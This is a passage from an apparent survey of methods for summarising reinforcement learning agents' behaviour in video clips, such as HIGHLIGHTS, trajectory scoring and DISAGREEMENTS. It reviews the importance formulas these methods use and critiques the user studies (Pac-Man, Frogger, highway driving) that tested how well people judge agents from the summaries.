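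HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version only for the hardest pair (p = 0.007). People also did worse on this pair with basic HIGHLIGHTS than in the first experiment, which made it easier to beat, although the difference stayed significant when Amir and Amir pooled the basic version's data from both experiments. (The later article by Huber and colleagues places this gain at the middle pair in its text and at the hardest pair in a figure caption. The caption agrees with the original paper.)

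A single clip may account for much of the variant's gain. Many participants mentioned that the ghosts caught Pac-Man in a clip from its summary of the weakest agent, and others pointed out that the second agent ate ghosts. Different participants could see different random clips, but each agent seems to have had just one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. If so, the responses of 48 viewers show that this pair of summaries worked, but reveal little about whether another run of the algorithm would also have selected a clip of a death. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), who use HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a baseline for written summaries in *SySLLM*, note that people's interpretation of a policy depends heavily on the examples they see.

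### Confidence did not follow accuracy

HIGHLIGHTS sometimes improved participants' judgements without making them more confident. In the first experiment, participants were significantly better at telling the middle and best agents apart with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second, they did better overall with HIGHLIGHTS, again with no difference in confidence.

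Conversely, for the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than basic HIGHLIGHTS did (odds ratio 2.82) but not significantly more accurate. Confidence and accuracy rose together only on the hardest pair. Amir and Amir also report two significant differences in confidence between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips in the first experiment, one in each direction. They assign both to the easiest pair in the text, so one of the labels must be wrong.

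Their explanation is that a short summary can feel sufficient because viewers do not know what it leaves out. This is a problem for anyone who decides how far to rely on a robot after watching five clips, and a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped.

Amir and Amir also showed participants two summaries of the same agent, made by different methods, and asked which was more helpful. On average, participants preferred HIGHLIGHTS to both simpler methods, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. They had no significant preference between HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and basic HIGHLIGHTS, even for the middle agent, which was one of the two agents that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had helped people choose between.

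### Every group watched clips

The two experiments are good evidence that it matters which moments people see. Amir and Amir used continuous clips around critical states, which Huang and colleagues' driving study lacked. But the HIGHLIGHTS, random and first-seen summaries each consisted of five clips of 40 states, so the experiments do not show that the surrounding states helped.

Participants' comments offer weak evidence both for and against the need for clips rather than stills. A viewer who wrote that the ghosts had caught the weaker agent must have seen what followed the dangerous moment, which a still taken just before it would not have shown. Remarks about an agent luring the ghosts and then eating them also depend on seeing a sequence. But other participants based their choice on how much of the maze the agent had cleared, which a single frame can show.

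Later experiments with the method have mostly kept the same design. Huber and colleagues had 133 people judge agents controlled by neural networks, and found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips led to better judgements than clips centred on randomly drawn states. Both kinds of clip had the same context window, so this is further evidence that selecting important states helps.

The benefit of selection also depends on the task. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what an agent valued most, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. People did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but there was no significant difference in a highway driving game. The researchers suspect behaviour on the highway varied too little for the choice of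 clips to matter.

Septon and colleagues showed some people HIGHLIGHTS clips and others still images of the same important states. They added bar charts of the agent's expected rewards to the stills rather than the clips, because they thought viewers would need time to read the charts. People who saw the stills and charts judged the agents' priorities better in both games. This shows that such charts can more than make up for the missing context when people are judging what an agent values. Because the stills came with charts, the study can't show how well stills would have worked on their own.

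### One absurd action can dominate the score

Subtracting the worst Q-value makes a state's score depend on an action the agent may never take. Suppose the arm is carrying a leg, and two sensible paths have Q-values of 9 and 8.9. A third action, with a Q-value of −20, would swing the leg into the table. The state scores 29, more than three times as much as the insertion, even though the choice between the two sensible paths barely matters.

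Huber and colleagues met this problem when they moved from the simple Pac-Man game, with at most four moves, to the Atari version, with nine. Some of the nine overlap, since pressing "left" and "up-left" often has the same effect. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action learns little about its value, so the lowest Q-value may be arbitrary. They therefore subtracted the second-highest value:

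$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The state with the absurd action now scores 0.1. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) used the same scoring formula for the version of HIGHLIGHTS they tested their own method against. Septon and colleagues used it for Pac-Man but kept the original formula for the highway, where the agent had only five actions.

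The new score has a weakness of its own, which appears when two actions are equally good:

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the leg | 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Inserting the leg | 9.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Inserting the leg, with two good ways to push | 9.0, 9.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 8.0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Carrying the leg, with one absurd action | 9.0, 8.9, −20 | 29 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

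In the third row, a tilted push would still jam the leg, but best minus second-best gives the insertion the lowest importance of the four states. Overlapping actions should cause the same problem in Atari Pac-Man. If an agent valued "left" and "up-left" equally, the gap would be zero even with a ghost one step behind. It seems the score works there because the agents neglect the duplicate actions. Septon and colleagues observe that redundant actions always had low Q-values. On a robot arm, which can usually make the same movement in many slightly different ways, an engineer would have to group equivalent actions before using this formula.

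Some agents have no Q-values, only a probability for each action. For these agents, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the difference between the best and worst Q-values with a score based on the gap between the two highest probabilities. Like the entropy test of Huang and colleagues, this score measures how strongly the agent prefers one action rather than how much the choice affects the outcome.

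Amitai, Septon and Amir take a more expensive route. They have the simulated agent take its second-best action, let it continue for seven steps, and compare the value of the state it reaches with the value of the state it would have reached by its preferred action:

$$I(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $V$ is the agent's estimate of the reward it can still expect from a state, $p$ marks the preferred course, $q$ marks the alternative, and $k$ is the number of steps. Because the simulation carries out the alternative, the score no longer depends on the agent's guess about an action it has rarely tried, though it still depends on how the agent values the state it reaches.

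### A weak agent chooses poor examples

All these scores rely on the agent's own estimates, which are least reliable in the agents that people most need to check. The summary of such an agent may leave out the most important moments, as with the badly trained arm whose Q-values barely differed at the insertion.

Amir and Amir acknowledge this limit and offer it as one of two possible reasons why people had no significant preference for HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the weaker agents. The other is that those agents had fewer skills to show. As a remedy, they propose combining the importance scores of several agents. Amitai and Amir did something similar with two agents, putting their values on a common scale and adding them. This helps if the agents have different blind spots, but two robots with the same training are likely to share them.

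Amir and colleagues suggest using human judgement instead. People would program their own strategies for a task, and researchers would look for the situations that many of these programs treat as special cases. For the chair, a programmer would almost certainly write separate instructions for the insertion, whatever the arm's Q-values are. This takes far more work than reading values from a trained network, and Amir and colleagues propose it as a research direction without testing it.

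### Rare events can look common

A state's importance does not depend on how often it occurs. If ghosts catch Pac-Man in one of five clips, a viewer cannot tell whether this happens in every game or happened once in 50. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice by a single event, and concluded that a summary should also convey how likely its states are. Random clips do this because common situations appear in them more often, but people made worse choices with them. A count beside each clip, such as "3 of 50 games", might show how common the situation is while still allowing clips to be selected by importance.

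Another answer is to choose some situations because of how often they occur. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has separate highlights for frequent and infrequent situations, alongside other kinds, each with about five seconds of video. One version of its summary shows six examples, one of each kind. A viewer who knows that a clip comes from the "infrequent" group is less likely to mistake it for the agent's usual behaviour. But each kind uses a clip that could have shown another important state.

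### One state determines a clip's rank

HIGHLIGHTS ranks each clip by the score of one state. The other 39 states have no effect on the ranking, so a clip does not rank higher for passing through many critical states. Suppose one clip has a single state that scores 8.0 during otherwise uneventful carrying. Another peaks at 7.9 and has ten more states above 7, because the arm is working a leg into a tight hole. HIGHLIGHTS ranks the first clip higher.

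Long critical stretches like the one in the second clip may be normal on physical robots, as the insertions by Xu and colleagues' robot arms suggest. Amir and Amir mention computing importance for an entire trajectory as a possible extension, and later works, including *Know your Trajectory* (2025), have pursued it.

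## Scoring whole trajectories instead of single states

HIGHLIGHTS picks a moment and then adds the moments around it. Other researchers select whole sequences, either by where they start and end or by a score averaged over all their states. They hope each clip will then show a complete piece of work, such as freeing a jammed leg and fitting it properly.

### From a bad position to a good one

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) look for stretches in which the agent recovers from a bad situation. They compare states by their value $V(s)$, the future reward the agent expects. A state is a local minimum if all the states the agent has seen follow it have at least as high a value, and a local maximum if none has a higher value. For the chair-assembly arm, a leg jammed at a tilt could be a minimum and a leg seated in its hole could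 be a maximum.

The method builds a map of the states the agent has visited, with the estimated probability of each move between them. A version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the most likely route from a minimum to each maximum, and the method keeps the route with the highest product of probability and final value. Suppose the arm has a 40 per cent chance of working the jammed leg into its hole, a state with a value of 10, and a 60 per cent chance of putting it back on the table, a state with a value of 5. The products are 4 and 3, so the clip shows the leg going in, even though the arm is more likely to put it back on the table.

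The context in such a clip lets viewers see a problem, the agent's response and the result. But the result is always good by the agent's own estimate. If the arm never recovers from some kinds of jam, these clips won't show those jams.

### One long clip against four short ones

Sequeira and Gervasio tested their summaries with the video game Frogger, in which a player guides frogs across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs to reach lilypads. They trained three agents. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average in 2,000 test games. Another saw cars from so far away that it lingered on the road, and it averaged level 2.0. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others, and never left level 1 because it would not jump onto the logs.

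The researchers recruited 82 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 77, dropping those who did badly on a quiz about the game or rushed through the survey. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary. Each summary showed all three agents side by side, and the instructions called them "players". People said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, then rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. About 42 people evaluated each kind of summary.

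The sequence summary was a single clip of up to 80 states. Most of the other summaries had four clips of 21 states, or 84 in all, so viewing times were probably similar. One of these showed two minima and two maxima in separate clips. It is the natural comparison for a sequence that connects a minimum to a maximum.

Sequeira and Gervasio compared people's relative ratings of the three agents with the agents' relative performance. They scored the difference from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the greatest possible mismatch.

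| Summary | Distance for "can reach advanced levels" | Distance for "needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Two minima and two maxima, in separate clips | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Four states in which the agent was certain what to do | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Two frequent and two infrequent states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Six clips, one of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

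The sequence did about as well as the separate minima and maxima. The paper reports no significance tests on these distances, so the small differences between the top four rows mean little. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend sequences particularly when viewing time is limited, but one clip of up to 80 states may not save any time compared with four short clips.

The results are more mixed when each agent is judged against its own record. For the agent that dawdled, the separate clips gave a better match than the sequence on both advanced levels (0.73 against 0.91, where lower is better) and need for help (0.27 against 0.55). For the best agent, the sequence gave a much better match on where it needed practice (0.01 against 0.47 for the clips). A sequence that ends in success may represent a good agent accurately but make a mediocre one look better than it is.

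People were most confident after watching the sequence and least confident after the six mixed clips (p = 0.00075 for that pair). The test across all eleven summaries gave p = 0.047, which Sequeira and Gervasio do not count as significant.

No summary gave people an accurate picture of the agent that avoided the river, partly because of the scoring. The researchers counted the places where an agent lost lives as the places where it needed practice. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and saying that it needed practice there lowered the accuracy score. The measure also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 3,027 of the 4,326 lives lost by the agent that dawdled.

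Choosing sequences by the agent's own values does have one advantage, as the river-avoiding agent shows. That agent's highest-valued state had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to its left. A sequence ending there would show a viewer that the agent had learned to aim for the riverbank instead of the lilypads.

Even the short clips had ten states on either side of the selected moment, so the study compares two ways of providing context and has no condition without it. The context also meant that viewers sometimes could not tell which moment a clip was supposed to highlight. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed this while preparing the short clips and added fades around the moment to help.

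### Averaging importance over a trajectory

*Know your Trajectory*, by Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), scores every state in a trajectory and takes the average. Each state's score is the HIGHLIGHTS gap between the best and worst Q-values, $\Delta Q(s)$, multiplied by a term meant to measure closeness to the goal:

$$I_\tau=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{s\in\tau}\Delta Q(s)\times\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

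Here $|\tau|$ is the number of states in the trajectory and $V(s_{\text{final}})$ is the value of the goal state. The second term is needed because a wide gap between actions does not show whether the agent is making progress.

An average reflects the length of a critical stretch, which a single peak does not, but it can also obscure one decisive moment. If the final state is worth 10 and every earlier state is worth 9, the closeness term is 0.9 throughout. A carrying state with a gap of 0.3 then scores 0.27, and the insertion, with a gap of 8.0, scores 7.2.

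| Trajectory | Calculation | Average score | Largest gap in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 carrying states, then the insertion | (9 × 0.27 + 7.2) ÷ 10 | 0.96 | 8.0 |
| 99 carrying states, then the insertion | (99 × 0.27 + 7.2) ÷ 100 | 0.34 | 8.0 |
| 10 states of tidying loose parts, each with a gap of 0.5 | (10 × 0.45) ÷ 10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The tidying ranks above the longer trip with the leg, even though no choice made during the tidying matters much. Ranking by the largest gap would put the tidying last. The problem may be milder on physical robots, where an insertion can last hundreds of control steps, but an arm can still lose its grip on a part within a few steps.

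### Good landings at the top of the ranking

Clifford F and colleagues tested the score on trajectories collected throughout training, which included both good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash costs 100, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way, and an attempt counts as a solution at 200 points. The researchers ranked the trajectories by several scores and compared the top five under each:

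| Multiplier applied to the Q-value gap | Average reward | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Value on a scale from lowest to highest | 120.59 | 1,000 |
| How decisive the policy is (from its entropy) | 121.27 | 871 |
| How far the chosen action's value exceeds the average | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Value relative to the goal state | 207.13 | 319.2 |

When trajectories were scored by the Q-value gap alone, all five ran to the 1,000-step limit. The craft was probably hovering or drifting, since a landing or a crash would have ended the attempt. When it hovers near the ground, one wrong burn may have serious consequences, and the average gap stays high for as long as it hovers there. This baseline is also an average, whereas HIGHLIGHTS ranks clips by their peaks, so the result does not show that the new score beats HIGHLIGHTS.

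In Acrobot, an agent swings a two-part pendulum until its tip rises above a line. The top five trajectories took 68.8 steps on average with the new score and 70.0 with the gap alone. The difference totals six steps across the five trajectories, and one trajectory could account for it. Both sets were far better than the reward threshold of −100 on the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* page.

The closeness term probably does not measure closeness in Acrobot. The agent loses a point for every step before it reaches the line, so a state 60 steps away is worth roughly −60 and a state five steps away roughly −5. The formula drops the minus signs, so it gives the more distant state about twelve times the weight, whatever the value of the goal state. In LunarLander, the alternative of scaling the state's value from lowest to highest hardly improved on using the gap alone. The good result there therefore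 depends on this particular formula, and the idea that progress towards the goal explains it needs more support.

Sorting trajectories by reward is a simpler way to find those with high rewards, and no importance score can find five with higher rewards. The LunarLander result shows that the importance score tends to rank successful landings highly, but a score meant for explanation should pick out what people need to see, and Clifford F and colleagues did not test theirs on people.

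### Forcing a different action at each step

After ranking the trajectories, Clifford F and colleagues go through the top one state by state. At each state, they make the agent take an action other than the one it originally took, then let it follow its policy again. These rollouts start from states on the agent's own path, whereas those of Frost and colleagues start from unfamiliar states.

A plain clip of the chair leg going in cannot show whether the straight push was necessary. Viewers can see that the push was necessary if the simulated arm has to do something else at that moment and the leg jams. If the arm has to take a detour while carrying the leg and still fits it, they learn that the direct path mattered little.

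In Acrobot, every forced deviation from the selected trajectory took longer to reach the line. In LunarLander, every deviation earned a lower reward, though some did not take longer. When the researchers started from the trajectory chosen by the Q-value gap alone, some deviations did better than the original. They consider this explanation confusing, but it could be more useful to someone inspecting a robot because it shows a better action that the robot did not take.

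The comparison also favoured the selected trajectory. It was the best of a highly ranked group, so many alternatives would probably have done worse even if the forced action did no harm. A fairer test would also rerun the agent from each state with its original action.

A single forced action may change too little to see. Amitai and colleagues found this in a highway driving game when they chose states by their Q-value gap. The car soon returned to its original path, and the videos with and without the forced action looked almost the same. The researchers suggest forcing a series of actions instead. A robot arm would need a series even more, since each of its actions is brief.

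Experiments with related methods give mixed evidence on whether showing alternatives helps people. When Amitai and colleagues asked people what the driving agents valued most, those who saw the alternative outcome alongside the real one answered 42 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 31 per cent for those who saw an ordinary summary. Amitai and colleagues do not report whether that difference was significant.

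In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) searched for changes to a car's earlier actions that would have prevented a crash. They showed ten crashes to each of 60 people. Everyone learned which action to change, but only half also learned what to do instead. In nine new crashes, both groups found the right action about 42 per cent of the time, and they proposed a successful correction in 17 and 18.5 per cent of cases. The group that had seen the alternatives was nevertheless significantly more confident (p = 0.034).

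Their computer experiments give a better reason to look beyond single states. Changing one action at the state with the largest Q-value gap prevented 23 per cent of the crashes, while a search that could change several actions prevented 89 per cent. The search could also choose which actions to change, which may explain some of its advantage. In a simulated tomato-growing task, where the usual remedy was to harvest sooner, the single change prevented 92 per cent of failures.

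### The best trajectory hides the failures

Clifford F and colleagues choose the trajectory with the best outcome, which leaves out the failures that a cautious buyer would most want to see. The robots that Ma and colleagues tested completed their chair in six of 15 attempts. This method would select one of those six and show, step by step, how much worse things could have gone, but it would not show any of the nine failures. Because the trajectories come from the whole of training, the selected one may also come from a different version of the policy than the one the buyer would use.

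Grouping trajectories and showing one from each group would make failures less likely to be left out. *IxDRL* (2023) extends the approach of Sequeira and Gervasio to neural-network agents and clusters whole trajectories by seven measures, including confidence and riskiness. In game scenarios, the clusters corresponded to distinct behaviours. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts the movements of simulated robots into 20-step segments, clusters them, and retrains a copy of the policy without each cluster to see how the policy's rewards change. This could reveal, for example, that long leaps give a running robot its speed but use a lot of energy.

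Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that ranking also explains little once an agent is fully trained, because nearly all its trajectories are about equally good. They propose finding the few critical states within one good trajectory and forcing different actions only in those states. For a landing of 319 steps, that would replace hundreds of rollouts with a handful, few enough for a person to watch.

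## Comparing two agents from the state where they disagree

Someone choosing between two robots would rather know what each would do in the same state than what one could have done if forced to act differently. *I Don't Think So*, by Amitai and Amir, presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that runs both agents from the same state and shows their trajectories together.

### Why two separate summaries can look the same

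HIGHLIGHTS summarises one agent at a time. Two competent agents may rank the same states highest and take the same action in them. For example, suppose two chair-assembly robots both push the leg in straight, but after a bad grip one puts the leg down and picks it up again, while the other carries it to the chair as it is. If their top clips all show clean insertions, a buyer who watched both summaries would think the robots were interchangeable.

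Summaries that look different can be just as hard to compare. If one video shows the first robot fitting a seat panel and the other shows the second robot tightening a bolt, the buyer still doesn't know how the second robot handles seat panels.

Which robot is better may also depend on what the user wants. Amitai and Amir give the example of self-driving cars, where some people want as much safety as possible and others would give up a little of it to arrive sooner. Buyers need to see how the cars differ, and a summary of each car's most important moments may not show this.

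### One agent leads and the other branches off

A disagreement state is any state in which the two policies choose different actions:

$$\pi_1(s)\neq\pi_2(s)$$

Most tasks have too many states to check every one, so DISAGREEMENTS checks only those that one agent reaches as it runs. Amitai and Amir call this agent the leader and the other the disagreer. Both always take the action with the highest Q-value.

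1. The leader acts in a simulator. In each state, the algorithm also works out which action the disagreer would take.
2. If the two actions match, the leader carries on.
3. If they differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the disagreer act alone for a fixed number of steps, recording where it goes.
4. The algorithm resets the simulator to the saved state. The leader then takes its own action and continues until the next disagreement.
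5. After ten simulated runs, the algorithm pairs each branch with the leader's course from the same state, ranks the pairs and keeps five.
6. The agents swap roles, and the algorithm repeats the procedure to make a second summary.

The swap is necessary because the leader determines which situations arise. If a cautious car leads, a reckless one branches off for only a few steps at a time and may never get deep into the tight gaps its own driving would create. When the reckless car leads, viewers can see what the cautious car would do if it started in such a gap.

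*Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) describes an example display in which two cars start from the same position on a highway. The car in a red box stays in the top lane, and the car in a black box moves to the bottom lane. Amitai and Amir also used Frogger, where each clip had four states before the disagreement and five after it. Highway clips were twice as long. The lead-up is the same for both agents because they separate only at the disagreement.

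Two agents may disagree at several steps in a row, which would produce a string of nearly identical clips. The algorithm therefore never uses two clips that start or end in the same state, and limits how many states any two clips can share. It also drops a disagreement if the two agents are back in the same state one step before the end.

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, because it isn't possible to recreate exactly a physical state such as a chair leg in mid-fall. It also needs a short list of possible actions, because two robots with continuous controls would choose slightly different actions in almost every state.

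### Scoring a disagreement by where it leads

Many disagreements are trivial. In an earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir describe two agents that are both heading for a point diagonally up and to the right. One moves up first and the other moves right first. A useful ranking would put such disagreements near the bottom.

The ranking uses both agents' Q-values, which may be on very different scales. The algorithm first converts each agent's values to a scale from 0, the lowest value that agent gives any action in any state, to 1, the highest:

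$$Q'(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}$$

An agent's value for a state is its highest $Q'$ there. Adding the leader's value and the disagreer's value gives a combined value $V(s)$ between 0 and 2. The last-state importance of a disagreement is the difference in combined value between the states that the two agents reach after $h$ steps:

$$I=\left|V(s^{L}_{+h})-V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

Suppose car A's Q-values run from −20 to 80 and car B's from 0 to 10, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both cars come up behind a slow lorry. Car A overtakes on the left, which it values at 60 (0.8 after rescaling), against 20 (0.4) for the right. Car B overtakes on the right, which it values at 8 (0.8), against 3 (0.3) for the left. By each car's estimates, the other is making a poor choice. Yet ten steps later, both are in the middle lane with the lorry behind them.

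On another stretch of road, the lorry in front starts to brake gently. Car A moves to an empty lane and car B stays where it is. Each car only slightly prefers its own action, by 0.04 for A and 0.03 for B. But car B also stays in its lane at the next step, and the one after that. Ten steps later, A has an open road and B is almost touching the lorry.

| Disagreement | Preference for own action (A + B) | Combined value of A's last state | Combined value of B's last state | Last-state importance |
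|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking on the left or right | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.82 + 0.80 = 1.62 | 0.80 + 0.81 = 1.61 | 0.01 |
| Changing lanes or staying behind the lorry | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65 | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 | 1.10 |

A score based only on the moment of disagreement would rank the overtaking far above the braking lorry. Amitai and Amir considered such a score, which they named BetTY, for "better than you". They chose last-state importance for the summaries instead, because the agents' estimates may be wrong and two agents that strongly disagree may still soon end up in the same place.

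The algorithm also needs the states after the decision to judge whether a disagreement matters, because an agent's Q-values assume that the same agent makes all the later decisions. Car A's Q-value for staying behind the lorry reflects that A would probably change lanes one step later and lose very little. None of A's Q-values covers the case in which B keeps driving, so the algorithm has to let B drive to find out where B's choices lead.

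Viewers may not need to see those states. Once the algorithm has picked the state with the braking lorry, a researcher could show it as a still image with two arrows, one for each car. Amitai and Amir did not test this.

The common scale also has a weakness, because it depends on each agent's most extreme values. If car A gave a single action a value of −920, its range would be 1,000 points wide. Its values for overtaking on the left and right would become 0.98 and 0.94 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, so car B's estimates would largely decide the ranking.

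### Choosing the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir first tested the method on three agents that played Frogger. The expert trained for 2,000 games and scored 110,000 points on average. The limited-vision agent trained for just as long but was less able to detect approaching cars, and it scored 55,000. The mid-range agent trained for 1,000 games and scored 50,000. After checking that HIGHLIGHTS worked for agents with very different levels of skill, Amitai and Amir chose agents that could all play reasonably well.

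Seventy-four people recruited on Mechanical Turk chose the better player in each of the three pairs and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other group also watched two videos per pair, but each video showed both agents, with a different agent leading in each.

| Pair | Extra correct choices with DISAGREEMENTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
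| Expert and limited-vision | 49 percentage points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 49 percentage points | 0.000017 |
| Limited-vision and mid-range | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

The percentage points come from the effect sizes in the earlier version of the paper. These are rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between two success rates when every answer is either right or wrong. Even if everyone in the DISAGREEMENTS group had picked the expert, a gap of 49 points would leave the HIGHLIGHTS group at 51 per cent. So people who watched the separate videos did about as well as chance at best, although the expert scored about twice as many points as either rival.

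The third pair is less clear-cut, because the "correct" answer depends on a difference of 5,000 points between averages over only ten games.

### The clip that made the expert look indecisive

Comments from the HIGHLIGHTS group suggest what went wrong. One participant called the expert "very indecisive" and thought the mid-range agent had a plan. Amitai and Amir suspect that this impression came from a single clip in which the expert's frog seems indecisive as it leaps between logs.

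If they are right, the surrounding context caused the mistake. A still image would have shown a frog on a log with an arrow pointing to the next log, which gives viewers no reason to call the frog indecisive. The clip showed several jumps but not their purpose, if they had one.

A DISAGREEMENTS clip makes this kind of misreading less likely because the rival starts from the same log. If the rival's frog gets no further, the expert's jumps look less bad. Participants who saw these clips wrote that they preferred the expert's path, or that the expert was pushing further ahead.

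The odd clip also makes the size of the benefit uncertain. Both 49-point gaps come from pairs that included the expert, while the gap for the pair without the expert was 24 points. HIGHLIGHTS might have done much better with a different clip of the expert. The 24-point gap may be a better guide to what the method usually adds, though it is also possible that disagreements with the expert were more revealing.

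### Cars with different aims

In the second study, 45 people compared three simulated cars with different rewards. All three earned rewards for avoiding collisions. The first also earned them for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, the second for keeping away from the nearest vehicles, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane, at the bottom of the screen. Participants compared the right-lane car with each of the others and said which car showed more of a given trait. Everyone used both kinds of summary.

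For the right-lane and distance-keeping cars, people answered significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to chance on one question. All the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the bottom lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane.

DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some of its clips showed the clear-lane car with no traffic in its lane, so that car drove faster than the right-lane car and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

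Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task, but that is too strong, because a study of 45 people could easily miss a moderate disadvantage. Most participants found the two methods equally helpful. Among the rest, more thought DISAGREEMENTS was helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

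The scoring formula may have contributed to the mixed results. Adding the two agents' values works well when the agents have the same aim and one of them makes a mistake. When their aims differ, the values can cancel out. Suppose a fast car ends up ahead of the traffic and a cautious car ends up with plenty of space around it. Each values its own position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. Both positions have a combined value of 1.4, so the disagreement scores zero and the clip goes to the bottom of the ranking, even though it would show a buyer how the cars differ.

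Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the branching procedure but look for disagreements of this kind. They attribute a disagreement to preference rather than ability if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents strongly favour their own action.
- Both value the state where they disagree about equally.
- Ten steps later, each is about as satisfied with its own position as the other is with its own.

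The researchers tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. A safety-oriented policy slows down and merges behind the other car. They compared it with four policies that received increasing rewards for making progress, running 1,000 episodes for each comparison.

| Weight on progress | Where the policy merges | All disagreements with the safe policy | Disagreements of preference |
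|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind the other car | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | In front | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | In front | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | In front | 2,756 | 927 |

The total number of disagreements reveals little, since the two policies in the first row chose different actions 1,490 times despite having the same strategy. The method also correctly found no disagreements of preference between policies trained with the same rewards, or between a capable policy and one that had barely been trained.

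Gajcin and colleagues explain these cases with a sentence listing which features each policy prefers to be larger or smaller, such as the car's speed and position on the road. They did not turn the cases into clips or test them on people. A clip of one car pulling in behind and the other in front would probably be much easier to understand.

### Both agents on one screen

We can't tell from the Frogger result whether choosing disagreement states helped, because the two groups' videos also differed in other ways. DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on one screen, which makes them easier to compare whichever states are chosen. Amitai and Amir also slowed these videos down so that people could follow two frogs at once. Because both agents appeared in both videos, viewers saw each agent in ten clips, compared with five in the HIGHLIGHTS group.

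In a later experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) kept the display the same and varied the situation. They analysed the choices of 280 people who trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Each person watched the agent play and corrected its actions. The system then updated the agent with whichever of its ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. A fourth group only read that the agent had changed. Everyone went through five rounds.

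The first group saw the two policies on the board they had just used for their corrections, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly more often than those who saw the original board (p = 0.003) or a random one (p < 0.0001).

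The benefit was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the most contrasting board chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the original board. The system had picked the new policy because it agreed with corrections made on the original board, which is probably why that board misled people. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board alone (p = 0.04). The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfying they found the explanations.

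So the choice of situation matters even when everyone sees both policies side by side. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat each person's judgements over several rounds as independent. The experiment also can't show how much the side-by-side display helps, since no group watched the policies separately.

Even when shown the most contrasting board, people misjudged harmful updates more than a quarter of the time. A policy can perform much better than another on one board and still be worse on average.

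Solomon and colleagues used the game's true scoring rule to find the board where the two policies contrasted most, whereas DISAGREEMENTS relies on the agents' own estimates. They also let both policies play from the start of the board for up to 70 steps, so people compared whole attempts at the task instead of a few steps before and after one decision.

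## Whole-journey comparisons of crowd-navigation robots

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, by Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, also shows people two policies attempting a whole task. Each clip follows two simulated robots through the same crowd, from a fixed starting point to the end of the journey. An algorithm controls the crowd, searching for movements that make the robots behave as differently as possible.

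### Why continuous actions always disagree

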